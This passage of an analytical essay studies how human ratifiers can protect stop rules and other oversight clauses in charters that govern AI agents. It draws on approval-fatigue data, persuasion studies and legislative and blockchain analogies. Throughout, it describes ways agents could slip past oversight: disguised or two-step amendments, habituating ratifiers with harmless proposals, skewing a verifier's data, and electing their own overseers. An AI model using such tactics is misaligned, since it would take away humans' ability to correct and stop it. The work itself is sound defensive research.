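Researchers could gather evidence on the fourth premise by hiding amendments known to weaken the charter among harmless ones and measuring what share of them the ratifiers catch, with and without help from agents. The harmless amendments are needed because a ratifier who refused everything would catch every weakening but be useless.

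### What makes the clause bind

Careful drafting can prevent the two-step amendment, but the charter also needs something like the separate program suggested earlier, which would block any change a human hadn't approved. The simulated towns of Akkil and colleagues already run on this kind of software, which blocks any action that fails its conditions, whatever the agent argues. For example, an agent can't vote from outside the town hall.

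Ghoroghi's verifier applies this idea to physical equipment, since every command to the equipment is supposed to pass through it. Ghoroghi warns that a faked sensor reading, or a command sent through another channel, would defeat the charter without changing its text. The design also relies on version control to record each change to the rules. This would help people discover an unratified amendment afterwards, but wouldn't by itself prevent one.

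Some changes that affect the protection never count as amendments. The verifier recalculates its margin of error every week from its own past mistakes. If the margin fell from 1.2 degrees to 0.4, the highest prediction allowed under the ceiling would rise from 26.8 to 27.6 without anyone's signature. This is reasonable if the model has improved, but dangerous if agents can influence the data, and Ghoroghi expects agents to look for places where the model is weak. The proposed defences include a limit on how often an agent can resubmit a plan and wider margins where data are scarce.

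*AgentCity* relies on four "clerk" agents, supplied with the system, to run its procedures. One clerk writes the code for laws that the agents pass. An automatic check compares the code's settings with the approved text, but the paper's security analysis assumes that the clerks are trustworthy. The analysis also acknowledges that the design has no remaining defence if the human panel is compromised and most agents are hostile.

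A stop rule is easier to enforce than most oversight clauses because somebody can cut the power. A right to inspect agents' records has no such backup, since the inspector depends on the agents to keep honest records. To test the fifth premise, researchers could reward a team for getting an unratified amendment to take effect by any means, including false signatures, altered software and agreements outside the charter. The team's failure after serious effort would be better evidence than a proof that the charter's wording has no gaps.

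### When the rules no longer fit

Even if all five premises hold, a protected rule can become harmful when circumstances change. Niranjani and colleagues tested this by changing the multiplier in the public goods game without changing the fixed constitution. Including the first comparison, they did 180 runs. At a multiplier of 0.75, the group loses a quarter of what its members put into the pool. If all six players contribute ten tokens, each gets back seven and a half.

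| Pool multiplier | No constitution | Rules the agents wrote | Fixed rules from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The fixed constitution went from best to worst because the other groups improved while its own score hardly changed. Agents in those groups could see the new multiplier and contribute less, whereas agents under the fixed rules still had to contribute all ten tokens and punish anyone who didn't. Agents that wrote their own rules did better than those without a constitution at every multiplier, so their rules were useful even though they never included costly punishment.

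The experiment did not test ratification, because its fixed constitution had no amendment procedure. That makes the constitution closer to an unamendable clause than to a charter with an outside ratifier. At a multiplier of 0.75, a human ratifier could have let the agents drop the rule that they contribute everything. But the human would have had to learn that the multiplier had changed and believe the agents' claim that the rule was now harmful, which agents that wanted to escape a useful rule would also make.

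Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by starting with rules from the search program and letting agents amend them as conditions change. Under simple majority voting, agents could then repeal the punishment rule that none of the self-governing groups had proposed. Adding a human ratifier to half the runs would also test ratification. Runs with the multiplier at 1.5 would show whether agents try to repeal a rule that helps the group and whether the human stops them. Runs at 0.75 would show how long the group has to live with a harmful rule while it waits for consent.

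## Whether human ratifiers can judge what they are asked to approve

A veto protects a charter only if its holder notices what an amendment does. Ratifiers may miss a harmful change because they barely read it, can't follow it, or are persuaded by its proposers. They may also understand the change and approve it because they stand to gain.

These failures need different remedies. Fewer amendments would help a tired ratifier, but not one who doesn't understand thermal models. A course in thermal models wouldn't remove the conflict of interest of a ratifier whose bonus depends on the amendment.

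### Approval by habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people handle these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

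Human testers blocked only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that evaluates each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and did equally well in long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and let through only six that they blocked.

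In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans it submits for approval.

A charter amendment resembles a plan more than a command because it sets out in prose what will happen over a long period, so ratifiers might read amendments with more care than the testers gave to their prompts. However, the rate at which people reject plans doesn't measure how well they detect harm. People send plans back because they prefer another design or have changed their minds, and Anthropic doesn't report planting dangerous plans to see how many users would catch. A ratifier who refused 39 per cent of all amendments could therefore still approve every one that weakened the stop rule.

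The testers also had less reason to be careful than a ratifier would, because they weren't protecting their own code. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas agents could disguise an amendment. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing human approval with its own automated check, so it had an interest in humans doing badly. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and those changes are the closest thing in software to an amendment of the stop rule.

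Amendments may not be rare. At the rate the agents in the Claude town added articles, a ratifier there would have read fifty in less than a month. That is less tiring than fifty prompts in one sitting, but a habit of approving could still form. Agents could encourage the habit by proposing a long series of harmless amendments before the one they care about. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request, and concludes that referring every request to such a reviewer can be less safe than referring fewer. It didn't test real reviewers, but the testers' decline from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with this. A limit on how many amendments agents may propose each month would help with both problems.

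Having several ratifiers also helps, if any one of them can veto. Suppose seven principals each have the testers' 13.6 per cent chance of noticing a harmful amendment, independently of the others. At least one would notice it 64 per cent of the time. If four of the seven had to object, they would stop the amendment less than 1 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that the principals each read the amendment itself, not one shared summary.

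### Describing the effect

People do much better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of eighteen actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who approved or denied each action blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven and allowed 94 per cent of the actions that the day's tasks required.

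One likely reason is that Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a command. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yan's participants also had reason to stay alert, with only eighteen decisions to make and more than a third of the actions out of bounds.

Some evidence suggests that the wording of a request affects whether people can judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found 31 in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

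Legal drafting can hide an effect in the same way. The earlier proposal to drop the margin of error from the temperature test in Ghoroghi's building reads like a simplification. A ratifier could judge it much more easily if told that a plan at the limit would become twenty times as likely to overheat the room. A charter could require every amendment to come with a statement of its effect, but the agents proposing the change will often know the subject best, so they would be the obvious ones to write the statement and could make it misleading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks in which a harmless-looking summary exploits a reviewer's trust in automation.

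### Work beyond the reviewer's knowledge

Careful reviewers can also miss defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their success at finding defects varied widely between tasks, while their confidence stayed much the same. A charter's designer therefore can't tell whether ratifiers understood an amendment by asking how confident they are.

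Medicine offers evidence on how specialists respond to bad advice from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms for 40 cases, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists gave wrong ratings more than half the time when the AI misled them.

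The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) seem to have resisted bad advice better. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they gave up a correct first judgement for a wrong suggestion 38 times, or about 7 per cent, and corrected a mistake of their own 29 times. The 7 per cent understates how often bad advice misled them, because the 560 include cases where the advice was good. But these experts had made their own estimates before they saw the AI's. A ratifier could easily do the same by writing down what an amendment appears to change before reading anybody else's account of it.

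Such habits help only when humans can understand the subject. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government implicitly assume that rulers and ruled understand roughly the same things. Legislatures can delegate to a central bank because they can assess its performance and take the power back. If the agent understands far more than the people monitoring it, that check fails, and Rost argues that other checks fail too because they depend on the same human ability to oversee. A charter with a ratifier, an auditor and a court would then have much less protection than it appears to, since none of the three could understand the amendment. Rost is writing about a hypothetical superintelligent authority, whereas a competent engineer could understand any amendment to Ghoroghi's charter. The practical problem for charters like that one is finding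 such an engineer.

### Proposers who argue well

Agents that want an amendment will presumably argue for it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found too little evidence to say whether language models or humans persuade better. In more recent experiments, the models persuaded better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested persuasion on 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

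The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

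The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

These participants had little personal stake in the outcome, and their policy opinions couldn't be checked against a correct answer. A principal deciding on the stop rule has more to lose and may be harder to persuade. Still, the result suggests that a charter should limit the length of the proposers' case and require them to submit it in writing. A delay might also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This wouldn't help a ratifier who signed the same day, but a charter could require a second signature some weeks after the first. The follow-up doesn't show how much of the effect would have faded by then.

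Another option is to train ratifiers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who learned how language models work by acting out their training were harder for AI to persuade.

### What the NetX board might miss

The human board in the NetX design could have several of these weaknesses at once. Ruan, who designed it, raises three doubts. Board members may come to know so much less than the AI institutions they oversee that they let those institutions decide in practice. They may also run out of time, because they ratify amendments, approve the creation and closure of these institutions, and hear final appeals. And because they belong to the NetX Foundation, they have a conflict of interest whenever a decision affects the foundation's finances.

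An overloaded board would be hard to spot from outside. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that institutions with more to review than they can handle keep approving at the usual rate, with little examination.

Ruan proposes four remedies, none of which is in the framework yet. The board would gain a minority of independent members from universities, regulators or businesses with no financial interest in the Foundation. Committees of AI institutions would handle routine amendments, and the board would keep its veto only over changes to core safety rules. Members would have to abstain from decisions that affect the Foundation's economic position. Over time, NetX's voting members would elect more of the board.

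Outside members seem the most useful of these safeguards, although if they are a minority they can only warn the others unless each member has a veto. Abstention works when one or two people have a conflict of interest, but here most of the board would share the same conflict, so abstention would leave the outsiders to decide alone.

Leaving routine amendments to AI committees would save the board a lot of reading. But somebody has to decide which amendments are routine, and the change to the temperature test would probably look routine. If the committees decide, they control which amendments the board sees.

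Ruan proposes elections but doesn't discuss one of their risks. Agents could cast many of the votes in NetX, so they could help choose the people whose consent they need.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends a stricter separation, in which nobody who benefits from an approval may give it. It also recommends choosing reviewers with the expertise to evaluate the AI's output. A small organisation may struggle to do both. The person who knows most about a building's thermal model probably works for the building's operator, who saves money when the ceiling is looser. The organisation could meet both requirements by paying an outside engineer a fixed fee.

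### AI advisers to the ratifier

Besides the agent that reviews amendments for its board, NetX plans an AI institution that would test each amendment against every existing provision to see whether it weakens a safety rule. These advisers might make up for what the board lacks, or they might return the decision to the kind of system the board exists to check.

One argument for AI advisers is that they can read the hundredth amendment as carefully as the first. Several advisers can also catch errors that one would miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93.

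Advisers who disagree can help people judge unfamiliar subjects. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about a technology they didn't know. When two AI debaters argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI argued for one answer, sometimes the false one, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Groups that voted after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, reached 65.3 per cent, but discussion among their members did not improve accuracy.

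A ratifier should hear one adviser for the amendment and one against, and several ratifiers should vote without conferring, but the gain is modest. Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, and a board that is right 65 per cent of the time would still get about one decision in three wrong.

The opposing argument is that somebody who can't assess an amendment can't assess advice about it either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The adviser was always right for some people and always wrong for others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whether to trust their adviser, following the accurate one 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent.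 Without those answers, the inaccurate adviser persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the accurate one 38 per cent.

Ratifiers are mostly in the position of the people who never saw the answers, because a flaw in the stop rule may go unnoticed until someone needs to stop an agent, perhaps years after the vote. They may also trust an AI too readily from the start. In another of the experiments, people followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. Explanations may not protect ratifiers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made doctors less accurate, even when the system showed visual explanations.

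Human ratifiers could find amendments harder to judge as AI systems become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate outperformed the other oversight methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the system under oversight grew stronger.

How much of the decision passes to the advisers depends on what the charter lets them do. If an amendment takes effect once an adviser clears it, the adviser is effectively the ratifier. If advisers can only raise objections, the human still decides. Objections are also easier to check than assurances that an amendment is safe, which no single example can prove. To show that the new temperature test is weaker, an adviser needs only one plan that the verifier would reject today and accept after the amendment, such as one with a predicted temperature of 27.9 degrees. The ratifier can run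 that plan through both versions of the test.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses this kind of checking, where a person tests an AI's claim without understanding all the reasoning behind it. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Both error rates should be fairly low for a ratifier comparing two outputs from the verifier, if the agents can't tamper with the verifier.

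An adviser limited to objections can still fail by not objecting when it should. All seven errors that Litvak's reviewers missed were deletions, and agents can weaken a charter by deleting a sentence. A ratifier's adviser can catch deletions simply by comparing the amendment with the existing charter line by line, which Litvak's reviewers could not do because they saw only the altered papers.

Too many objections would also be a problem, since ratifiers would learn to ignore them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and misses. In an earlier version of its check on an agent's actions, the first stage blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of a small set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped. A second, more careful stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Amendments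 to an oversight clause should be far less frequent than an agent's commands, so a designer can accept more false alarms.

Anthropic also hides the agent's messages from the check, so that the agent's arguments can't affect whether an action is approved. The check did worse in tests when its input included those messages and the output of the agent's tools. An adviser on amendments could likewise receive the old charter, the new text and the software that enforces them, without the agents' case for the change.

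In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had already agreed to, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier. An adviser to a ratifier could make the same mistake, so it should never decide whether consent to one amendment also covers the next.

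## Limiting the veto by subject, direction and time

Asking humans to approve every amendment uses up their attention and delays changes that nobody minds. A designer can limit the veto to certain clauses, to changes in one direction or to a fixed period. Each limit saves effort, but agents could exploit the freedom to make the remaining amendments without approval.

### Two costs of consent

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the basic trade-off between external costs and decision-making costs in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. External costs are the harm a person expects from decisions that others make without that person's agreement. Decision-making costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement.

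As a decision rule requires more people to agree, external costs fall. They reach zero at unanimity, because everyone can then block a decision that would harm them. Decision-making costs rise, and steeply near unanimity. When a proposal needs only some of the members, its supporters can replace anyone who asks too much with someone who asks for less, but when it needs all of them, each member can hold out for most of the benefit.

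In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a rational person would choose the rule with the lowest total cost, and would want stricter rules for decisions that could do more damage. In their example, a zoning board may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners to change the permitted use of a plot, since the change could cost them a lot.

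The theory assumes that people can tell when a decision would harm them, but a human ratifier may not notice.

### Reviews in series

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organisation's structure affects its mistakes. In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs approval from two reviewers in turn, while in a polyarchy either reviewer's approval is enough. If each reviewer approves a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*), according to *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985).

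Suppose two reviewers judge projects independently, and each approves 80 per cent of good projects and 40 per cent of bad ones. A hierarchy, in which both must approve, passes 64 per cent of good projects and 16 per cent of bad ones. A polyarchy, in which either can approve, passes 96 per cent of good projects and 64 per cent of bad ones. Requiring a human to ratify the agents' vote creates a hierarchy, so it blocks more bad amendments than the vote alone, but also more good ones.

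The *p*² formula assumes that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. That is optimistic here, because the human may well miss a flaw that ten agents have missed, or one that their polishing has obscured.

### When ratification is worth its cost

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often amendments are harmful and how much harm they do. Among amendments that the agents have already passed, *b* is the share that are harmful, *H* is the average harm from a harmful one, and *G* is the average gain from a good one. The ratifier rejects a harmful amendment with probability *d* and a good one with probability *f*. Each proposal also causes a loss *c* from delay and the attention it takes.

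On average, the ratifier prevents harm of *b·d·H* per proposal, but loses (1 − *b*)*·f·G* in good amendments and *c* in delay. Ratification is therefore worth having if

*b·d·H* > (1 − *b*)*·f·G* + *c*.

If, purely for illustration, one amendment in ten is harmful, *H* is 100, *G* is 5, *f* is 0.3 and *c* is 1, the condition becomes 10*d* > 2.35, so the ratifier must catch more than 23.5 per cent of harmful amendments. The testers who blocked 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands would fall short of this threshold, while the people who read plain descriptions and blocked 59.6 per cent would meet it.

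The answer depends heavily on *b*, the share of amendments that are harmful. If *b* is 5 per cent, the ratifier must catch more than 48.5 per cent of the harmful amendments to be worth having. If *b* is 2 per cent, even a ratifier that catches all of them does more harm than good.

The condition compares a ratifier only with no protection. With the original numbers, a ban on amendments would prevent harm worth 10 per proposal and lose gains worth 4.5, for a net benefit of 5.5. A ratifier does better than the ban only if it catches more than 78.5 per cent of harmful amendments. But if *G* is 20, the ban produces a net loss of 8 per proposal. A ban does the most damage when a clause has become obsolete, because good amendments are worth most then.

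A designer won't know most of these numbers, so Ghoroghi adapts Buchanan and Tullock's idea by comparing worst cases instead of expected costs. A rule belongs in the entrenched part of the charter if the worst harm from letting those present amend it exceeds the worst harm from rigidity and delay. The harm from amendment usually falls on absent people, such as future tenants.

Suppose the designer knows only that between 1 and 10 per cent of amendments are harmful. Leaving the clause to the agents could lead to a loss of up to 10 per proposal, while entrenching it could lose at most about 2.5 through delay and missed improvements, so the criterion favours entrenchment. But this holds only if entrenchment prevents enough of the harm. A ratifier who catches 13.6 per cent of harmful amendments prevents at most 1.36 of the 10, which is less than the loss from delay and missed improvements.

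### Consent only for listed clauses

The simplest way to improve the figures is to require consent only where harm is likely. Suppose that 20 of every 100 amendments affect oversight, and that these include 9 of the 10 harmful ones. For those 20, a ratifier is worth having if they catch just over 4 per cent of the harmful ones, so even the inattentive testers would qualify. For the other 80, no ratifier is good enough to be worth having.

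*AgentCity* divides control of its economy's settings between humans and agents. Humans set the rules that evaluate agents, such as how quickly reputations change and when the system freezes suspicious work. Agents set budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds through the laws they pass.

The drawback of limiting the veto to a list of subjects is that it doesn't cover harmful amendments that touch nothing on the list. For example, agents that control budgets could leave a right of inspection in the charter but stop paying to store the records that inspectors need.

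Somebody also has to decide which amendments fall under the list. The UK's *Parliament Act 1911* gives the unelected House of Lords much weaker powers over "money bills", which deal only with taxes, spending and similar matters. The Speaker of the House of Commons certifies which bills qualify, and no court may question the certificate. This avoids lengthy disputes, but it gives the decision to an officer of the chamber that benefits. Agents shouldn't have the power to decide whether an amendment to a stop rule falls under the list.

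A charter can instead list the grounds for a veto. ENS, which gives readable names to blockchain addresses, lets holders of its token vote on changes to its software and spending. A proposal that passes waits two days, during which a Security Council of eight people can cancel it. ENS (2026) lists the grounds for cancellation, such as a violation of its constitution or a vote won through bribery, and excludes mere disagreement with a proposal.

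The software doesn't check the council's reasons, however, so any five members can cancel any waiting proposal. A public charter and signed agreements bind them to the list, and members who knowingly exceed it can lose their seats. A designer might accept a similar arrangement for human ratifiers, since a wrongly cancelled amendment can usually be proposed again.

### Consent to loosen, but not to tighten

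A charter can also require consent only for changes that weaken a rule. Article 25 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly lets national ministers strengthen or add to the rights of EU citizens without a full treaty revision, but not remove any. Each member state must still approve the change, so the procedure is simpler than a full revision but still not easy.

For a stop rule, the designer could also let humans tighten it without the agents' votes. Under the mutual veto in the earlier example, the agents could block any increase in oversight, and a human whose ideal was 7 could end up accepting 6. If the human can tighten the rule alone, they can accept 6 and then raise the level to 7, so the agents gain nothing by offering less than 7, even though they still write the proposals.

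This also makes trials safer, because a human who tries a looser rule for a month can restore the old one if it goes badly. But it makes package deals less likely, because agents that offered more work on the principal's projects in return for weaker oversight would expect the principal to accept the work and then tighten oversight again.

When several principals share a charter, the power to tighten it needs its own limit, because one principal might use it to hamper a competitor's agents.

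It is harder to tell whether an amendment tightens or loosens oversight. Suppose agents propose that two officers must agree before anyone stops an agent. This would make stopping an agent harder, though the agents could describe it as an extra safeguard against abuse. Similarly, longer records seem to strengthen inspection, but they can weaken it if they become too long for anyone to read. The safest default is to treat an amendment as a loosening if any ratifier thinks it might be one.

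### Silence as consent

A deadline prevents a ratifier that doesn't respond from holding up an amendment indefinitely. Under the EU's passerelle clauses, a national parliament's silence counts as consent after six months. The British rule for money bills is stricter. If the Lords haven't passed such a bill unamended within a month, it normally becomes law without their consent, even if they voted against it.

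Lido, a blockchain service with its own voting body, gives objectors three days before a proposal can take effect. A short deadline works for people who watch proposals closely, but agents could exploit it by submitting an amendment just before a holiday or submitting fifty at once.

Suppose a ratifier has time to read only half of the proposed amendments, and rejects 40 per cent of the harmful ones and 30 per cent of the good ones they read. If silence counts as consent, the ratifier stops 20 per cent of all harmful amendments, and the net benefit is about 0.3 per proposal, using the earlier illustrative figures. If silence counts as refusal, the ratifier stops 70 per cent of harmful amendments and 65 per cent of good ones, and the net benefit rises to about 3.1.

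Treating silence as refusal does better in this example because good amendments are worth little. With *G* at 20, both rules do more harm than good, and treating silence as refusal is worse. A designer can therefore count silence as approval for routine amendments but not for changes to oversight.

### A veto that only delays

The British Parliament Acts give the Lords a suspensive veto over most other bills, which lets them delay a bill but not stop it permanently. If the Commons passes the same bill in two successive sessions and the Lords reject it both times, it can become law without their consent. At least a year must pass between the bill's second reading (the main Commons debate) in the first session and its passage through the Commons in the second.

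England and Fox (2026) explain in *The assisted dying bill* that running out of time counts as rejection. A bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales fell because it ran out of time in the session that ended in 2026. The MP Lauren Edwards then announced that she would bring it back, and the Hansard Society (2026) expected its second reading on 11 September.

The Commons has rarely needed its power to override the Lords. The Institute for Government counts seven Acts passed over the Lords' opposition since 1911, and three more cases in which the Lords gave way in the second session. These figures don't show how many bills ministers changed to avoid a delay, and the veto may have most of its effect through such changes.

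The second bill must be virtually identical to the first, so the Commons can't use the procedure for a text that the Lords have never seen. But this also makes it hard to fix a fault discovered during the delay. The Commons can suggest changes to the Lords, but according to England and Fox, it has formally done so only twice, and the Lords have never accepted one.

The Commons has also used the procedure to shorten the delay. The 1911 Act originally let the Lords hold up a bill for two years across three sessions. According to a UK Parliament briefing, the Commons passed the Parliament Act 1949 without the Lords' consent and cut the delay to one year across two sessions. Opponents of a ban on hunting with dogs later challenged the 1949 Act, but the country's highest court upheld it in 2005.

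The Lords keep a full veto over bills that would extend a parliament beyond five years, so a majority in the Commons can't postpone an election on its own. In the 2005 case, several judges said that the Commons couldn't use the two-step amendment described earlier to get around this, by first removing the veto and then extending its own term. A charter for agents should say in advance whether such an amendment is allowed, because agents may have no court to decide.

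A year's delay gives voters, newspapers and MPs time to change their minds. Ten agents that share a goal will probably vote the same way a year later, so a delay protects humans only if they can act during it.

Lido takes deposits of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and earns a return by using them to help run the network. Depositors receive a token called stETH, but holders of another token, LDO, vote on the rules. LDO holders can therefore pass a change whose risks fall on depositors. Lido's dual governance makes depositors outside ratifiers of a sort, though they can only delay a decision.

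Lido's *Dual Governance* describes the system in use since July 2025, in which depositors object to a proposal by locking their stETH in a separate account. Once they have locked 1 per cent of all stETH, the proposal has to wait between 5 and 45 days, depending on how much they lock. LDO holders can cancel it during that time, and the objectors can then take their tokens back. At 10 per cent, the software blocks all proposals covered by the system until the objectors have exchanged their stETH for ether and left. Ethereum processes withdrawals through a single queue, which can take weeks or months, so a short fixed delay might end before some objectors could leave.

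In the discussion under Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, a forum user asked whether one hostile depositor could use the veto to delay a useful change. A contributor replied that locking up 1 per cent of the deposits just to cause a delay would be expensive. This threshold makes frivolous objections unlikely, but small depositors have to find each other quickly to reach it.

Runtime Verification, a firm that reviewed the design, examined the risks that the delay might never end or that a proposal might take effect before depositors could react. It proved that a delay ends within a calculable time unless enough depositors object to trigger the block on proposals.

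A deadlock is still possible if a security committee has paused withdrawals, because the objectors can't leave and the block can't end. Lido's *LIP-28* gives a separate group the power to break the deadlock if two of its three subcommittees agree.

Human principals could have a similar right to withdraw their agents, data and money before an amendment takes effect. The threat of withdrawal might persuade the other agents to drop the amendment. But this right protects only people who have something to withdraw. If the agents run a building's heating, a tenant can't avoid the consequences by withdrawing an agent, so a veto that only delays amendments isn't enough to protect a stop rule there.

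### A veto that expires

An expiry date provides a way to remove a veto that has turned out badly. When ENS first approved its Security Council, alextnetto.eth, in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council*, explained that the two-year limit was meant to avoid "perpetuating centralized power". After two years, anyone could call a function that removed the council's power.

The Security Council's first term was to end on 24 July 2026. Under the renewal that avsa.eth proposed in *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, only a token-holder vote could extend the veto, so the council couldn't prolong its own power. But this also made the council dependent on the voters it was supposed to restrain.

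The renewal failed, with 1.14 million votes for and 3.86 million against, according to ENS DAO's *[6.48][Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* (2026). ENS's co-founder Nick Johnson voted against it, saying that he supported renewal but not with those members. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* (2026) reports an estimate that he controlled about 3.26 million tokens. If so, the renewal would have passed without his opposition, by 1.14 million votes to about 0.6 million.

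Johnson then proposed a new council, which includes him, and the proposal passed a few days before the old council's power ended. ENS therefore had no gap in protection, but one large voter had been able to decide whether the veto continued and to influence who held it.

If a human veto lapses unless seven agents renew it, agents with the same power could end it just by abstaining. The designer should instead put the expiry date on each loosening of the rule. If humans agree to relax a stop rule for six months, the old rule returns after that unless the humans decide otherwise.

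A charter also needs to specify what happens if a scheduled review doesn't take place. The UN's promised review conference never met, and nothing changed as a result. A charter for agents could bar any further loosening of its rules until the ratifiers have completed an overdue review.

### How many ratifiers must object

When there are several ratifiers, the designer chooses how many objections it takes to defeat an amendment. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) analyses how the level of agreement a committee requires affects the tradeoff between accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones.

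Suppose five people each independently reject 40 per cent of harmful amendments and 10 per cent of good ones. The table uses the earlier figures for *b*, *H* and *c*.

| Objections that defeat an amendment | Harmful amendments stopped | Good amendments stopped | Net benefit if *G* = 5 | Net benefit if *G* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 41% | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 66% | 8% | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 32% | 1% | 2.1 | 2.0 |

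If three objections are needed, the group catches fewer harmful amendments than one member would alone. Majority voting improves on individual judgment when people are usually right, but here each person misses most of the harm. Requiring two objections is a good compromise because it works well whether good amendments are worth a little or a lot. The loss from delay is set at 1 in all these cases, although it would really be larger with five readers than with one.

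The ENS council illustrates the risk of raising the quorum for a veto that people must actively use. Its new members need five signatures out of eight to cancel a proposal, up from four. This makes the veto harder to abuse, but it also makes attacks harder to stop. If each member has an even chance of noticing an attack and signing within the two days, the council would stop 36 per cent of attacks, compared with 64 per cent under the old threshold.

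### Emergency routes

A charter that takes weeks to change needs some way to respond to urgent problems. Lido gave a committee single-use buttons that pause important parts of its software. According to Lido's *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026*, a pause lasts 11 days, one day more than twice the time governance needs to react, so voters have time for a second vote if the first fails. Lido has since proposed a successor to the buttons, partly because replacing used or expired ones took so much work.

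The pause leaves the rules as they were, but another of Lido's emergency powers can remove the depositors' veto. On a committee of seven, four members can block proposals and five can turn off dual governance entirely, returning control to the LDO holders. This arrangement was meant to guard against software faults and to end on 20 June 2026. Contributors then proposed extending it by a year, arguing that AI tools were helping people find faults faster. The argument is reasonable, but it could probably be used to justify another extension in 2027.

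An attacker can also exploit emergency rules. Beanstalk, a blockchain project, normally made proposals wait several days, but two thirds of the votes could carry one out early in an emergency. In 2022 someone borrowed enough voting power to use this exception, held it for a single transaction, and took about $77 million of other people's assets. Agents that can copy themselves might gain a temporary majority in a similar way. A second vote a week later, limited to agents that had been members for some time, would make this harder.

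An emergency power over a stop rule should let its holder pause agents or suspend an amendment, but not loosen the rule. But in some emergencies, no available command satisfies every entrenched rule. Ghoroghi describes one in which a heatwave coincides with a chiller fault and a limit on the power supply. The designer should ask the ratifiers in advance which rule to set aside in such a case, because there won't be time to consult them during the emergency.

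### One clause under these rules

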